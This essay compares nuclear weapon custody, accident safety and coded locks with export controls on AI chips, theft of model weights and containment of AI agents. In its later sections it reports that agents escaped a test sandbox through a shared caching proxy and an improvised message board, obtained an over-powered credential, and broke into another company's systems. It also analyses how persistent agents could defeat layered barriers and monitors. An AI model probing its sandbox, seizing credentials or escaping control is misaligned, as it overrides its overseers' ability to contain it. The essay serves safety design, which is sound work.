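A level therefore describes a result, which buying a particular set of security products does not guarantee. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the scale to the know-how behind the models. They think the measures for the lower levels match good industry practice, which most leading developers "might already be implementing". Level 3 adds programmes against insider threats, and a company could probably achieve it while still working much like an ordinary company. Levels 4 and 5 would involve shielded facilities, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, and may be unachievable without government help.

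A claim qualified by "might" is weak evidence. The framework lets a developer rate itself, but a self-rating is no substitute for an outside inspection. If the leading developers have reached only the second level, they cannot count on stopping a dishonest employee, which is the purpose of the two-person rule.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

For custody purposes, chips are the closest equivalent to warheads because they are scarce, hard to make and impossible to copy over a network. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how smugglers usually go through a shell company in a third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and disappears. In 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of chip designer Nvidia, said there was no evidence of any diversion, but in December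 2026 he acknowledged to senators that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

Satellite positioning is no help, since the signals do not penetrate data centres and are easy to fake. The leading alternative uses the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, which modern AI chips can already produce. The server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time *t*, the distance *d* to the chip can be no more than

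*d* ≤ *ct* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Each millisecond of delay thus allows at most 150 kilometres.

Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server there gets a reply from it in 4 milliseconds. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 12.7 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in China, though it could be in Singapore. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed, so a realistic estimate is about 400 kilometres, but only the 600-kilometre limit holds whatever route the signal took.

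Slow processing and busy networks can make the chip look farther away but never closer, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. A reply after 20 milliseconds doesn't establish where the chip is, because it is consistent with Hainan and also with a congested line in Kuala Lumpur. If there is no reply, the chip may be in a smuggler's warehouse, or somebody may have switched it off for repairs. Even the proof from a fast reply assumes that nobody has extracted the secret key inside the chip. With that key, another machine near the server could answer in the chip's place.

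The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts location accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to identify most countries but not a building. In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), CSET judges timed signals backed by physical inspections to be the most workable method. It expects this method to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but also finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have had too little attention. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times the chip is resold, which in the Minot inquiry's terms would mean one register and one holder to answer for it.

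### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, to show whether anyone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. The permitted mechanisms include timed signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site. The requirement would take effect within a year of enactment, compared with 180 days in the first version. Companies would have to report any evidence of tampering and any failure of a mechanism to confirm that a chip is where it should be.

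By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it, with two other export-control bills, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, and he gave it on 3 December. Faisal (2026) wrote the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders could release the text within days.

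The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade group, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It and other groups wanted a technical review before any legislation and warned that the costs would be out of proportion to the results. Major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Another objection is that foreign customers may distrust a chip that reports to Washington and buy from the Chinese company Huawei instead. Nvidia, facing questions from the Chinese authorities, has publicly denied that its chips contain kill switches or back doors.

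Supporters reply that the scheme needs neither a kill switch nor a back door, and doesn't reveal the data on the chip. They say it doesn't need a new chip design either, because Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that a software update might cost less than a million dollars and take as little as six months. It also expected the system to need 100 to 500 timing servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

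Supporters now have the stronger evidence on whether chip tracking is feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. But on 30 November Nvidia announced, without giving a start date, that newer cloud companies outside the United States must install its tracking software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delay among other measurements, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It may work less well against people trying to defeat it than it does for customers who install it willingly.

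Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, raises a good objection from the other side. The committee's text provides for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced, so an owner who knows the date can arrange to have the right number of chips in the racks that day. The text also lets the Commerce Department decide whether to record every exported chip's location and user. Without that record, the government could learn that a particular chip had failed its check and still not know how many others to ask about.

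### When the count is right and something is gone

The comparison with nuclear custody is weakest on inventory. A careful count will eventually reveal that a warhead is missing, but a thief who steals a model's weights takes a copy and leaves the original in place, with the same name, size and fingerprint. An auditor can therefore confirm that nobody has deleted or altered the checkpoints, but can't tell how many copies exist elsewhere.

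A developer therefore has to catch the copying as it happens, by monitoring who reads the files and how much data is sent out. The files' size helps, because a large model's weights can fill a terabyte, and a thief taking one gigabyte a day would need almost three years to get them out. But a company serving millions of customers sends out far more than a gigabyte a day in ordinary traffic, so it has to set a strict limit on the data leaving the machines that store the weights. If the monitoring misses a theft, a later recount won't reveal it, whereas the Air Force could learn something by recounting its stockpile after Minot.

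Know-how is even harder to secure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and that a rival who learns the methods can train a similar model without access to the original weights. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival starting two years later would need about an eighth as much.

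Counting chips partly fills this gap, because stolen weights can't run without hardware. But a chip's location doesn't show how it is being used. A chip can be in the Malaysian data centre listed in its records and still be running a stolen model for a customer in another country. One of the bills attached to the defence package partly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad over the internet, and those chips would all pass a location check.

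The Barksdale crew found the warheads because they looked, and reported them at once because they had no reason to hide them. A stolen copy of a model is less likely to be reported, since whoever receives it has good reason to keep quiet.

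## Designing the system to fail safe

Good custody does not protect against an accident to a weapon that is where it should be. Early on 24 January 1961, a B-52 was flying on alert over the Atlantic with two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. The crew of a refuelling tanker noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The leak worsened until the bomber lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes, and the wing failed as the pilot prepared to land near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Bickelman (1961) investigated the crash for Sandia in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*. Five of the eight crew survived, and they reported that both bombs were still aboard when they bailed out, with every switch on safe.

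### Two bombs at Goldsboro

To drop a Mark 39 bomb on purpose, the crew pulled out its safety pins with a cord from the cockpit and sent an electrical signal that turned a switch inside the bomb from "safe" to "arm". After that the bomb worked by itself. As it left the aircraft, rods slid out, which started a battery and a timer. A pressure switch then confirmed that the bomb was falling, and a second battery supplied the high voltage for firing. A switch in the nose sent the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground.

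One of the Goldsboro bombs did nearly all of this without an order. The aircraft pulled the cord as it broke up, and the pins came out. The bomb's parachute opened, its timer ran to the end and both batteries came on. When the bomb landed, it sent the firing signal. It did not detonate because the arm/safe switch was still on safe.

The other bomb fell without a working parachute. It hit the ground after its timer had run for only 12 to 15 seconds, too soon for the high-voltage battery to come on. When workers dug out its arm/safe switch, the indicator read "arm". The impact had turned the indicator and wrecked the switch, but the switch's contacts had never closed. The bomb left a crater five feet deep and nine feet across, which the first people on the scene attributed to an explosion. Bickelman found that none of the explosive had detonated, but Sandia's own 1987 safety history, in a passage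 quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), says that it did. Searchers never recovered one component, which contained highly enriched uranium, and the government acquired the right to prevent digging there.

Bickelman concluded that the safety features of both bombs had worked normally. But the cord that let the crew pull the pins from the cockpit had also allowed the crash to pull them. In its fuller analysis, Sandia urged the Air Force to speed up a modification that would remove the cords, according to the National Security Archive's summary. Officials had approved this change a year before the crash, but nobody had yet modified these two bombs.

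### How close it came

In a 1969 document, Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, counted four safeguards on the bomb. One had no effect in the air and the aircraft's break-up disabled two more, Global News reported when the document became public in 2013. That left what Jones called "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". *Not Your Grandfather's Nukes*, an article Kurtz wrote for the Air Force, repeats an older count in which five of six switches failed, which also leaves one.

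That switch turned when it received 28 volts, and Jones thought a short circuit during the break-up could have supplied that voltage. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes, engineers mention some 30 incidents in which switches of this type had operated accidentally. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told officials in 1963 that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion.

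Maggelet (2013), who co-wrote a documentary history of nuclear weapon accidents, thinks that neither bomb came close to detonating. Arming and dropping one took at least 19 checklist steps by crew members in two separate positions. The bomb's own batteries could not turn the arm/safe switch, and two more safety switches lay behind it. Maggelet also read Jones's paper and was unconvinced, replying that in the earlier incidents only the switch had moved and no weapon's firing circuit had ever charged.

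The two other switches provide little further reassurance. One had already closed, according to Bickelman, and the other drew its current through the arm/safe switch, so it would not have been an independent barrier if that switch had failed. The earlier incidents are not very reassuring either, because only the arm/safe switch had operated in them, while at Goldsboro everything except that switch had operated.

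Maggelet is right that "one switch away" is not a probability. The bomb with the parachute was one failure away from a nuclear explosion, but nobody knows how likely that failure was. Thirty unintended operations in a thousand bomb-years would be a rate a hundred times higher than thirty in a hundred thousand, and the film doesn't give the total number of bomb-years.

### What the accidents taught the designers

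On 8 December 1964, B-58 bombers were taxiing on an icy runway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana during an exercise. Exhaust from one bomber hit another that was turning behind it. The second bomber slid off the taxiway, struck a concrete electrical box with its landing gear, and caught fire. According to the Defense Department account that Donnell reproduces, parts of the five nuclear weapons aboard burned. Crews removed the contamination, which stayed near the aircraft.

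Donnell draws two main conclusions from these accidents. First, an accident can resemble normal use. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft moves much like one dropped on purpose, so a timer or a pressure switch cannot distinguish between them. Second, a part may fail to keep a weapon safe in an accident it was not designed for. Fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may occur together, or one after another in the worst possible order.

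Sandia had trouble persuading its customers. Its engineers called one set of devices "goofproofers" because the devices kept a weapon from arming until it sensed the conditions of a real launch or drop. Air Force officers answered that they had no "goof off" personnel. In the 1970s the engineers mounted the burned and crushed parts from their tests on a board and took it to briefings. According to Stevens's history, which the National Security Archive published, some defence officials reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason".

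### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia built its later designs on three principles.

Isolation means keeping energy away from the parts that a nuclear detonation needs. Designers put those parts inside a barrier, which they call an exclusion region. Energy must be able to get in when the president orders an attack, so the barrier has a gate, called a strong link, that stays shut until it receives the right signal.

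Incompatibility means that the weapon responds only to energy or information that an accident will not produce. The Goldsboro switch lacked this property because it responded to 28 volts, which is ordinary aircraft power. A strong link instead needs a distinctive pattern, called the unique signal, which shows that a person intends to use the weapon. A random sequence would match a pattern of 20 two-way choices about once in a million tries. Incompatibility also helps with isolation, because every barrier leaks a little. Donnell explains that designers base the allowable leakage on the kind of energy that the parts inside respond to.

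Inoperability means that an accident severe enough to destroy the barrier will first destroy something the weapon cannot work without. Designers call this vital part a weak link. Suppose a fire ruins the weak link after time *t*ᵥ and breaks down the barrier after time *t*ᵦ. The weapon stays safe if

*t*ᵥ < *t*ᵦ.

In a small fire, neither the barrier nor the part the weapon needs to detonate fails, so the barrier still prevents detonation. In a large fire, the part needed for detonation fails first, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the barrier fails. Designers therefore need to know which part fails first, which they can work out from properties such as melting points, but they don't need to predict how hot a fire will be or how long it will last. The parts must fail in that order however the accident unfolds, including when the fire starts on one side of the weapon.

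Goldsboro and Bunker Hill show why a weapon needs all of these protections. At Goldsboro, a weak link would not have protected the bomb with the parachute, which was almost undamaged and could still work. That bomb needed a switch that 28 volts could not operate. But in a long fire even a good switch may eventually melt, and safety then depends on whether the parts behind it still work.

### Passive, few, independent and verifiable

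One rule for applying the principles is that a safety feature should be passive, meaning that it is already in its safe state and does not have to act. Brewer contrasts a car's air bag, which must inflate at the right moment, with a simple physical barrier.

The weapon should also have only as many critical features as it needs. Each one needs special control in design and manufacture, and sampling for as long as the weapon is in service. Fewer features are easier to check, and they leave fewer places where two parts that should be separate could be connected without anyone noticing.

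Safety subsystems have to be deliberately designed to be independent. Sandia normally requires three, two for accidents and one for ordinary conditions. Brewer lists ways to keep a single cause from defeating more than one of them. Designers can use different materials, put the subsystems in different places, make them respond to different kinds of energy, or assign them to different teams. Brewer also lists "no pre-storage of human intent information". A weapon that stored its own unlocking signal could send it by accident.

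Engineers must be able to identify what makes a feature safe, analyse it, test it, manufacture it consistently and verify the result. But no practical amount of testing can prove that a weapon meets the numerical safety limits, so Sandia describes its weapons' safety as "asserted", based on physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment.

Kurtz argues that these designs ended the era of the Broken Arrow and that critics should stop citing obsolete bombs. The designs are much better, but the lack of accidents since the Cold War is poor evidence of that improvement. The Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on routine alert in 1968 and took them off ground alert in 1991, so many fewer weapons have been near burning aircraft. Older weapons also stayed in service long after Sandia knew how to improve them. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, did not permanently ban the peacetime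 loading of one type of nuclear missile onto alert bombers until 1990, after senior officials had avoided questions about the missile's safety for years.

### Barriers around an AI agent

Isolation applies fairly directly to AI. OpenAI began rebuilding its training and testing environments for models after its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new network controls are meant to ensure that taking over one workload or supporting service does not by itself give an agent a route to the internet or to other internal networks.

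According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, high-risk code written by a model must run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps it away from the real one. Both the sandbox around the code and separate controls on the surrounding cluster of machines limit what the code can reach over the network. Other controls should prevent the code, or any service it has taken over, from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is also removing or isolating services that many workloads shared, including one through which the agents escaped in July.

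A blocked route is a passive safeguard because it stays blocked even if nobody notices a problem. The rule about keeping features few is harder to follow, because agents need software and data to do useful work. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the test agents' access to a caching proxy, a service that passes on stored copies of web content, was "entirely unnecessary". The new design still lets high-risk workloads use a cached-internet service when a task needs it. Somebody has to justify and check each such service because it creates an opening in the barrier.

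OpenAI calls its two network layers independent and wants overlapping, independent controls for every security objective. Sandia's designers use the same terms, but they also ask what single cause could defeat both layers, and OpenAI does not answer that in its plan. Two pieces of software can share an administrator's password, a code library or a mistaken assumption. OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If the guard and the agent come from the same family of models, they may share blind spots. Brewer recommends using different design teams and different materials to avoid this kind of shared weakness.

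### A signal of human intent

For its coding product, Codex, OpenAI recommends a mode called auto-review. When an agent attempts an action that requires elevated permissions, another model examines it first and, if it is risky, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. This reviewer was not running during the July tests, but in early experiments OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each sample of the July activity.

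The user's confirmation resembles the unique signal because the agent cannot proceed until a person has expressed an intention. But the user sees only the actions that the reviewing model flags, so an action it wrongly classifies as harmless can proceed without any human signal. A click on "yes" is also an ordinary signal, closer to Sandia's 28 volts than to a pattern that nothing else produces. People who see many such requests may approve them out of habit, and software that controls the user's screen might be able to click for them.

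Brewer's rule against storing the signal inside the weapon has a counterpart for agents, which is to keep any password or key that can approve an action out of the agent's reach. OpenAI's agents all used the same credential for a shared service, and OpenAI has since removed that credential from new research workloads.

Careful instructions also help, but they do so by reducing how often an agent attempts an attack. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during its cybersecurity test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. This doesn't strengthen the barrier an agent meets when it does attack, and the improvement isn't guaranteed to carry over to a new situation.

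### A part that lapses by itself

OpenAI's published plan contains no true weak link, meaning a part that the agent cannot work without and that reliably fails before the isolation does. The closest is a planned automatic stop. When monitoring raises a severe alarm, OpenAI pages its staff, and it is working on a way to end a test run if they do not respond within a short time. Stopping is a sensible default, but this is an active safeguard, like the air bag, because it works only if the monitor notices the problem, the timer runs and the stop command gets through.

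A permission that expires unless someone renews it is more like a weak link, because the agent loses access even if the operator does nothing. OpenAI says it is reducing "standing privileges", permissions that a user or program holds all the time, which is a step in this direction. However, expiry is only as reliable as the renewal process, a vulnerability that a component designed to melt does not have. In June 2026, before the July break-in, OpenAI's agents had used a faulty renewal service to obtain a credential with far greater powers.

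### An agent can look for a way round

The main objection to borrowing Sandia's method is that an agent, unlike a fire, can look for the weakest part of a barrier and remember what it learned from the last one. OpenAI now advises security teams to assume that models may find unknown flaws, exploit them and attack the controls directly.

The July incident shows how pressure on a barrier can grow. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board they had improvised. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to probe their sandbox and join the board. Daniel Alabi, an electrical and computer engineer interviewed in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), thinks OpenAI relied too heavily on a judgment it made at the start of the test. In Alabi's view,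 every new capability an agent acquires during a long task should prompt a new decision about whether to let it continue.

Independent barriers also protect less against a persistent agent than against a single accident. If each of two barriers fails once in a thousand attempts, an accident that tests both at once will get through one time in a million. But an agent that gets past the first barrier and keeps its position can then work on the second. On average it needs about 2,000 attempts in total, compared with a million if it had to get past both at once. If agents share what they find, all of them can use one agent's success.

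OpenAI defends layered controls on the grounds that agents would have to get round all of them simultaneously. This is true only if somebody detects and closes the first breach before the agents find a second. A barrier can work against an accident without any monitoring, but the value of each extra barrier against a persistent agent depends heavily on how quickly people notice that the previous one has been breached.

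Defenders of the approach reasonably reply that the search for gaps can be part of the test. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its research environments continuously, so that they find new gaps before a misbehaving agent does. Software changes can open a gap on any day, so a single inspection would soon be out of date. But the attackers in such a test may miss gaps that a more capable model would find.

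Sandia's designers did not expect weak links to stop a determined person. In an October 1961 report, Sandia treated deliberate misuse as a separate danger from equipment failure, fire and honest mistakes, and recommended separate measures against it, including coded controls and the two-person rule. By the same reasoning, simple fail-safe design is still useful for an agent that crashes, misreads an input or loses a tool, even if other measures are needed for an agent that resists.

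### When another safeguard makes things worse

Scott Sagan questions whether more safeguards make a system safer. In *The Limits of Safety*, and in later work on guarding nuclear sites, he argues that backups can do harm. They make a system more complicated, and may cause an accident themselves or hide one. People check less carefully when they know somebody else is checking, as happened at Minot, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

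Sagan's most striking example is the B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968. The Air Force kept a bomber circling there so that, if commanders lost contact with the base's early-warning radar, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or the equipment had failed. The bomber was meant to prevent a false alarm, but it carried four hydrogen bombs. If one had detonated near the base, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as they would have expected in a real attack.

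The years before Goldsboro show signs of the last problem, taking more risks. In February 1959 General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, called an accidental detonation "extremely remote", partly because of the controls aboard the aircraft and the two-person policy. His command was then preparing to fly armed bombers on routine alert. This fits Sagan's argument, but it doesn't show that better safeguards caused the flights, which also had a military purpose.

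An extra barrier can increase the total risk. Suppose each barrier fails once in a thousand accidents, independently of the others, and also has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster by itself. With two barriers, the total risk is about 21 in a million. A third almost eliminates the chance that all of them fail together, but its own chance of causing a disaster raises the total to about 30 in a million.

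Todd La Porte and other researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control were more optimistic about redundancy. They found that well-trained people with overlapping duties caught one another's mistakes if they talked constantly and could report errors without fear. They did not claim that such organisations would never have an accident. The organisations they studied also get constant practice, since a carrier's crew lands aircraft every day, while the guards of a nuclear weapon may never see the event they are meant to prevent.

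Sandia's rules address part of Sagan's argument. A passive barrier is less likely to cause an accident than a device that has to act, and having few features keeps the design understandable. The rules do much less about overconfidence among the people who decide how to use the weapon.

OpenAI's incident fits Sagan's argument closely. The agents escaped through a shared service that was partly a safety measure. It held copies of software packages so that agents would not have to contact public sites directly. Because every agent could reach it, they were able to use it both to communicate with each other and to escape. A reviewing model or a monitoring system can create the same kind of risk, since it needs wide access to do its job and whoever takes it over gets that access. OpenAI recognises the danger and recommends additional controls to protect the existing ones, but each addition will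 need the same scrutiny.

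## Locks on use and who holds the key

A strong link protects a bomb from accidents, but anyone who knows its signal can open it, and Sandia's designers usually did not keep that signal secret. Preventing unauthorized use requires a secret, which in American weapons is the code to a permissive action link, or PAL.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon's electrical system. The circuits that prepare the weapon for arming do not work until someone enters the code, so a crew can guard the weapon, load it and fly it for years without being able to detonate it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, states that such measures aim to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Delay matters because a thief who keeps a weapon long enough can try to defeat the lock.

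### An American sentry and an allied pilot

In the late 1950s the United States placed nuclear weapons on the bases of its NATO allies for allied aircraft to carry. American troops kept custody and were to hand the weapons over only when ordered. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases to see how this worked. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them.

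Agnew and the other visitors to a German airfield found a fighter on the runway with live nuclear weapons aboard and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. They asked him what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The United States still had formal custody, since an American soldier stood next to the weapon. The visitors thought the arrangement inadequate and possibly illegal. Sandia and Los Alamos then designed a coded switch to go inside the warhead. Its first name was the Prescribed Permission Link, according to Stevens's history of Sandia's safety work, published by the National Security Archive.

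On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, whether American or allied forces were to use them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had argued that the locks would protect against a deranged individual and deter a military unit from using its weapons without authority during a crisis.

When the Cuban missile crisis came four months later, some weapons had locks, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. The Turks controlled the missiles and the Americans controlled the warheads. Much as Agnew had advised the sentry, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on Kennedy's orders, instructed the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

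### How later locks differed

The earliest PALs were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Later versions had four, so that two people could each know half. Electromechanical switches followed, including one that a crew could operate from the cockpit. The newest types take codes of up to 12 digits and shut down after too many wrong tries. They also accept several codes, so a single message can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. Upgrading was slow, and in 1981, almost 20 years after Kennedy's order, mechanical locks still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

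Some systems put the lock in the launcher or aircraft. The 1996 manual describes such coded controls for bombers and land-based missiles. Bombers also had a simpler safeguard, a separate cockpit switch that required a second crew member to confirm the intent to release a bomb.

The Navy long preferred to control its weapons with objects and procedures rather than codes. On surface ships, a local commander kept a removable part that the weapon needed. This was too slow for submarine missiles, and a submarine might be unable to receive a code when it needed one, so the Navy required much of the crew to take part in a launch. According to Stevens, however, a safety review of one version of the Polaris missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could get around the procedures and start a launch by tampering with the equipment. The Navy thought modest changes would be enough, but the Pentagon's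 atomic energy office disagreed, and the Navy spent millions of dollars on changes. Submarines eventually received a coded control as well.

Practising for a launch can create an opportunity for an unauthorised one. In the 1980s the Army planned exercises in which a computer would run the countdown of a Pershing II missile and stop it one second before take-off. Stevens thought this made a deliberate unauthorised launch too easy and formally dissented. An Army captain, John Wagner, found the solution, which was a device in the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal.

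### Commanders who feared a dud

A locked weapon can't be used until its code arrives. If the headquarters that holds the code has been destroyed, or the radio is jammed, even a weapon in good order is useless. Military commanders resisted PALs for years because of this risk, which is a clear example of the always/never dilemma.

Commanders came to accept the locks partly because the locks let them disperse weapons while political leaders kept control. In a crisis, commanders want to spread weapons out so that an enemy cannot destroy or capture them all at once, but the more places hold weapons, the more people might misuse one. Locks reduced that risk, and by making it easier to disperse the weapons, they also made the weapons more likely to survive an attack.

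Even so, installation was slow. When Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, came close to war over Cyprus in 1974, the American defence secretary learned that many of the short-range nuclear weapons in the region had no PALs, and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. It took two more years to finish fitting the locks.

The most famous story about this resistance is disputed. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left it there until 1977. By his account, the crews' checklist included confirming that the dials showed only zeros, because the command worried more about being unable to launch in a war than about an unauthorised launch. After the story spread and Congress asked about it, the Air Force replied in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros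 to enable a Minuteman.

Blair was a better witness than most because he was describing his own duty in the early 1970s, but he was only one witness, and the Air Force flatly denied his account. Checklists from the time would settle whether he was right. If he was, the missiles' locks formally met the requirement but added nothing to the crews' other procedures, because the organisation that set the code didn't want the locks.

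Britain used almost no coded locks on its nuclear weapons. In 1966 the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, urged the defence secretary to fit them. The BBC's *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that the Royal Navy had objected, saying it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. The Royal Air Force's last nuclear bombs, retired in 1998, had a key much like a bicycle lock's. British missile submarines can still fire without a code from London, and rely instead on several officers acting together.

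No British weapon is known to have gone off or gone missing as a result, but a few decades without a known incident in a small force is limited evidence, for the same statistical reasons as the accident record. How far officers can be trusted also depends on the country. During the generals' revolt in Algeria in 1961, the French government reportedly detonated a nuclear device at its test site there to keep it out of the rebels' hands. A working lock gives a government a less drastic way to keep rebels from using a weapon.

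### Sharing the lock with a rival

The United States also had to decide whether to help other nuclear states lock their weapons. Locks on a rival's weapons make everyone safer by making it harder for a rogue officer to use them. But helping to build the locks may reveal how American weapons work, and may make the rival more willing to keep its weapons assembled and spread out.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that whether one state shares safety devices with another depends on the technology as well as the politics. If a device is simple, one state can describe the idea and the other state's engineers can do the rest. If it is complex, engineers from both sides have to work together for a long time, and each side risks giving away secrets about the weapon the device goes into.

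The American record broadly fits this. In December 1962, when PALs were still fairly simple, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear it. By the 1990s the locks were complicated and built deep into the warhead, and the Clinton administration declined to share them with China.

After 2001 the Bush administration spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons, but did not hand over permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use, as David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007. American officials had legal objections to sharing them, and the Pakistanis worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for turning their weapons off. The Pakistanis could not rule that out, because a lock's builder understands it better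 than its user does.

### Chips that stop without a licence

In January 2024 two American research organisations proposed building similar locks into AI chips, because chips are easier to count than copies of a model.

RAND described "offline licensing", in which a chip would come with a licence for a limited amount of processing and the user would renew it periodically to keep the chip running. RAND also described a fixed set, in which a chip would communicate only with certain others, so that a buyer could not combine many small purchases into one large machine. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed that chips should need an operating licence to run.

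Licensed chips resemble a PAL in keeping the code apart from the machine. But a PAL stays locked until somebody sends the code, perhaps once in the weapon's life, while a licensed chip works until a renewal fails to arrive. Someone therefore has to send a renewal every few weeks for as long as the chip is in use.

A shorter licence limits unauthorised use more tightly but makes accidental shutdowns more likely, so the designer has to balance the two when setting its length. Suppose a licence lasts 30 days and chips start requesting a new one after 15. A smuggler who steals a freshly licensed chip can use it for up to 30 days, and an honest user can keep working through a breakdown of the renewal service that lasts up to 15. If the regulator cuts both periods to a tenth, the smuggler gets only three days, but a breakdown of more than a day and a half can shut down the honest user.

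Parts of this already exist. Intel has sold server processors with features that stay off until the customer buys a licence. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, written after the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, still lists the licensed AI chip as a proposal. CNAS thought existing mechanisms would need hardening against skilled attackers. It also thought all countries with access to such chips would have to cooperate, since a buyer could otherwise go to a supplier whose chips have no lock.

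Companies have since built less ambitious tools. Nvidia's tracking software reports where chips are, and the Chip Security Act calls for proof of location and excludes kill switches. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that acts on credentials, not hardware. An operator can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says this works even if the agent tries to evade it. An agent that has obtained a credential MuleSoft does not control would be harder to stop.

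### A switch that other people can reach

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, objects that anyone who found a flaw in a switch for disabling chips could use the switch. Its objection was to the original version of the Chip Security Act, which required government departments to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work, including a kill switch. The same chips go into American and allied systems. If an attacker triggered the switch in chips that served a hospital or a power grid, and the equipment could not switch properly to a backup, people could die. Older chips might keep the flaw as long as they stayed in service.

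The Center's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while giving the government a way to listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The Center describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the back door, which is nearly the opposite. Clipper is therefore better evidence that users can evade a mandatory control than that criminals will take it over.

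A better example for the objection involves no attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update through a channel meant to protect Windows computers. The update crashed about 8.5 million of them in a few hours, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations.

The proposals concern data-centre chips for advanced AI, not the processors in hospital equipment, but this distinction protects hospitals less each year as they use more AI that runs in data centres. A stronger reply is that an offline licence needs no remote "off" command. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to block renewals until the licences ran out, which gives the defenders days or weeks to notice. Issuing licences on different dates would also keep them from all expiring together. These measures don't help if somebody steals the secret key that signs the licences, though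 the thief could use it to keep smuggled chips running, not to switch off legitimate ones.

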